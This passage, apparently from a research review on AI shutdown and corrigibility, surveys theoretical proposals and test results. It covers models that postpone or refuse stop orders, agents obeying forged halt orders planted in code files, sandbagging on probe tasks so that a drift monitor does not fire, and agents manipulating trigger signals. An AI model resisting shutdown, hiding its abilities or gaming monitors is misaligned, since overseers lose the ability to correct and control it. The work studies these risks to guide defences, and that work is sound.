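*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the main objection: the agent must already be trying to maximise a person's utility, and how to get an agent to do that is unsolved. The person must also judge well. If the person wrongly blocks 30% of good patches, deferring is worth only 6.3, and an agent trying to help does better by ignoring the off switch.

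The argument applies to an automatic trigger only if the agent can learn something about $U$ from a halt. A halt from a good integrity check provides this information, because an altered file often means that something has gone wrong. But the daily budget trigger fires at the same total whether the next repair would be valuable or harmful. The agent could still reason that the operator chose the cap on purpose, but if it is confident in its next repair, it might conclude that the operator would want an exception.

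### Preferences that ignore the length of a run

Thornley (2024) analysed an agent that can raise, lower or leave unchanged the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six assumptions behind Thornley's first theorem, including that the agent has consistent preferences and cares only about the consequences of manipulating the button, not the manipulation itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. The expected-value calculation above has the same structure, with a cost added.

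As a remedy, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a good five-hour run to a bad one, but has no preference between a five-hour run and a two-hour run, so it has no reason to give anything up for extra time. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents towards this in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

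Thorstad objects that picking a game length at random sacrifices performance. If a short game yields one coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent takes the long game, while an agent that picks at random averages 50.5 coins. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more rewarding.

The remedy applies to a human order or an automatic trigger whose only effect is to end the run sooner. It does not apply to the maintenance agent's soft drift flag, which suspends publishing without changing the length of the run. The agent still has preferences between runs of the same length, so it has a reason to avoid the flag.

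### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) for giving an AI the goal of being shut down. This goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities, because an AI that works out how to escape control would use that ability to shut itself down. People can offer to shut down a weaker AI in return for useful work.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a design for an AI whose goal is to be shut down. The AI runs inside two nested software enclosures, with an off switch between them. The outer enclosure is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it and reach the switch. For example, the designers could set up a public web page and shut the AI down the moment anyone visits it. An AI that gains free access to the internet, or learns to talk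 people into visiting pages for it, can then trigger its own shutdown at once.

Of the theoretical proposals here, only this one is designed as an automatic trigger on capability. It needs no probe tasks or statistics, and the agent gains by revealing its abilities. But the designers must foresee every dangerous ability and make sure each one lets the agent open the inner enclosure. The agent might also cause damage on its way to shutdown, or delay shutdown to finish other work. Soares and colleagues objected that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds. Conitzer shares Bostrom's worry about impatient developers, who might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure.

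The maintenance agent's policy would work badly for an agent that seeks shutdown, because the agent could get itself halted by altering one protected file. The operator would have to make sure that an ordinary halt doesn't count as the shutdown it seeks.

### Testing how agents respond to stop orders

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven current models respond to a stop order in the middle of a job. They cut off the record of an agent's work partway through, inserted a stop order and asked the model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the harness to check the order's digital signature.

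The jobs came from three sets, with 50 from each: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent). With six versions of the order and ten cut-off points per job, this made 63,000 tests. A response counted as resistance if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on working:

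| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench, such replies made up 14% of Qwen's responses and 20% of DeepSeek's. Counting them, both models failed to stop in more than a quarter of the tests.

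Another model sorted the resisting responses by the reason the agent gave:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the order looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| the task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| the work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| no reason given | 52% | 24% | 9% |

Stated reasons don't establish motives, and the fourth row looks more like confusion than resistance. But doubt about who sent the order can't explain all of the resistance, because 61% of resisting responses in the developer sessions came after the harness had confirmed the signature. In one such case, Kimi postponed a scheduled shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

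Two of the six orders resemble an automatic trigger. One is a notice from a scheduler, and the other warns the agent that it has used 95% of its token budget and must stop. When Biyani and colleagues ran the tests on the two benchmarks without the signature check, the budget notice failed to stop the agent in 21% of SWE-bench tests and 31% of Terminal-Bench tests, compared with 1% and 3% for an emergency halt in the name of a human overseer. The orders differ in more than their apparent source, and a bare "stop now" also failed 24% of the time on Terminal-Bench. But some agents treated the budget notice as a deadline. Kimi responded to one such notice with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

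Two models other than those tested rated how much each transcript looked like an evaluation, from 0 to 1. They gave the SWE-bench tests 0.95 on average, the Terminal-Bench tests 0.98 and the developer sessions 0.79. They gave transcripts of genuine use 0.81, so the developer sessions looked about as natural as real work. Nobody asked the tested models whether they recognised the tests. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the developer sessions are the best guide to their normal behaviour.

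A model that resists can't prevent the maintenance agent's harness from halting it. The tests also begin only after the shutdown order arrives. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would count as fully compliant, and so would one that kept its signal below the threshold.

### Stop orders from the wrong person

Agents can also be too obedient. *The Law of Stop* describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions and shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. In other tests in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to act on fake configuration commands and on instructions hidden in images, so the weakness isn't universal.

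Biyani and colleagues planted a false emergency halt in data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as code files and query results. In these runs the models had no way to check a signature, and obeying was the mistake:

| Model | Failed to stop on a genuine order, with signature check | Failed to stop on a genuine order, without it | Planted orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26% | 48% | 0 of 32 |
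| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29% | 7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 29% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 4% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1% | 7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 4% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6% | 23% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that stopped most reliably on genuine orders also tended to obey more false ones. DeepSeek was an exception, with low rates of both errors. The check made most models more likely to stop on a genuine order, but it made DeepSeek less likely to, mainly because more of DeepSeek's replies registered no decision. A more complicated procedure can therefore cause new failures.

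An automatic stop rule can avoid the problem of forged stop messages, because the harness can halt the agent without sending it a message. If the harness warns the agent so that it can save its work, the warning should come through a channel that outsiders can't write to. Otherwise, anyone who can add a comment to a code file might be able to stop the maintenance agent with a fake warning.

### An agent that hides what it can do

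A drift trigger depends on the agent showing what it can do, but a model may deliberately underperform on a capability test. *The Law of Stop* cites a 2024 demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The demonstration shows that a model can hide an ability, but it doesn't show that deployed agents do so on their own.

If the maintenance agent's true success rate at finding security holes rises to 45% but it deliberately keeps its test success rate at 15%, its CUSUM score will look like that of an unchanged agent. The drift trigger's failure to fire is therefore evidence of unchanged ability only if the agent tried. For bug fixing, the operator can compare results on the probe tasks with daily work. An agent that fixes hard bugs all week but fails easy ones in tests deserves a closer look. The operator can't make this comparison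 for finding security holes.

### Whether present agents have a motive

Thorstad argues that the evidence for shutdown resistance is weaker than it looks. The standard theoretical argument is that an agent needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal. He replies that an agent may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes, and that these may outweigh the benefit of continuing to run.

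Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, its GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, and also when they explained the reason for the shutdown.

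*The Law of Stop* mentions a less reassuring result from the same experiment: most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where an operator would normally put it. But it cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for any misbehaviour tested and far below the rates in contrived dilemmas.

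Thorstad's reply is persuasive about clear orders from a known source. Most of the models in *ShutdownMod* obeyed nearly all such orders, including Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that had resisted most. His reply is less persuasive about automatic triggers. Part of his case is that an agent asked to stop learns that someone expects harm, but the agent receives no request before a trigger fires. An agent can also manipulate a signal without any wish to survive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so to get around the scoring of their tasks, and the same motive is enough to make an agent keep a drift score low if halts reduce its reward.

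Little of this evidence shows how often agents manipulate the signals behind automatic triggers, so an operator should assume that they might and make manipulation less worthwhile. The operator can reduce $G-H$ by not counting halted repairs as failures. The operator can also reduce $p-q$ by making the probe tasks look like ordinary repairs, because an agent that can't tell the two apart can only lower its test score by also doing worse at its job.
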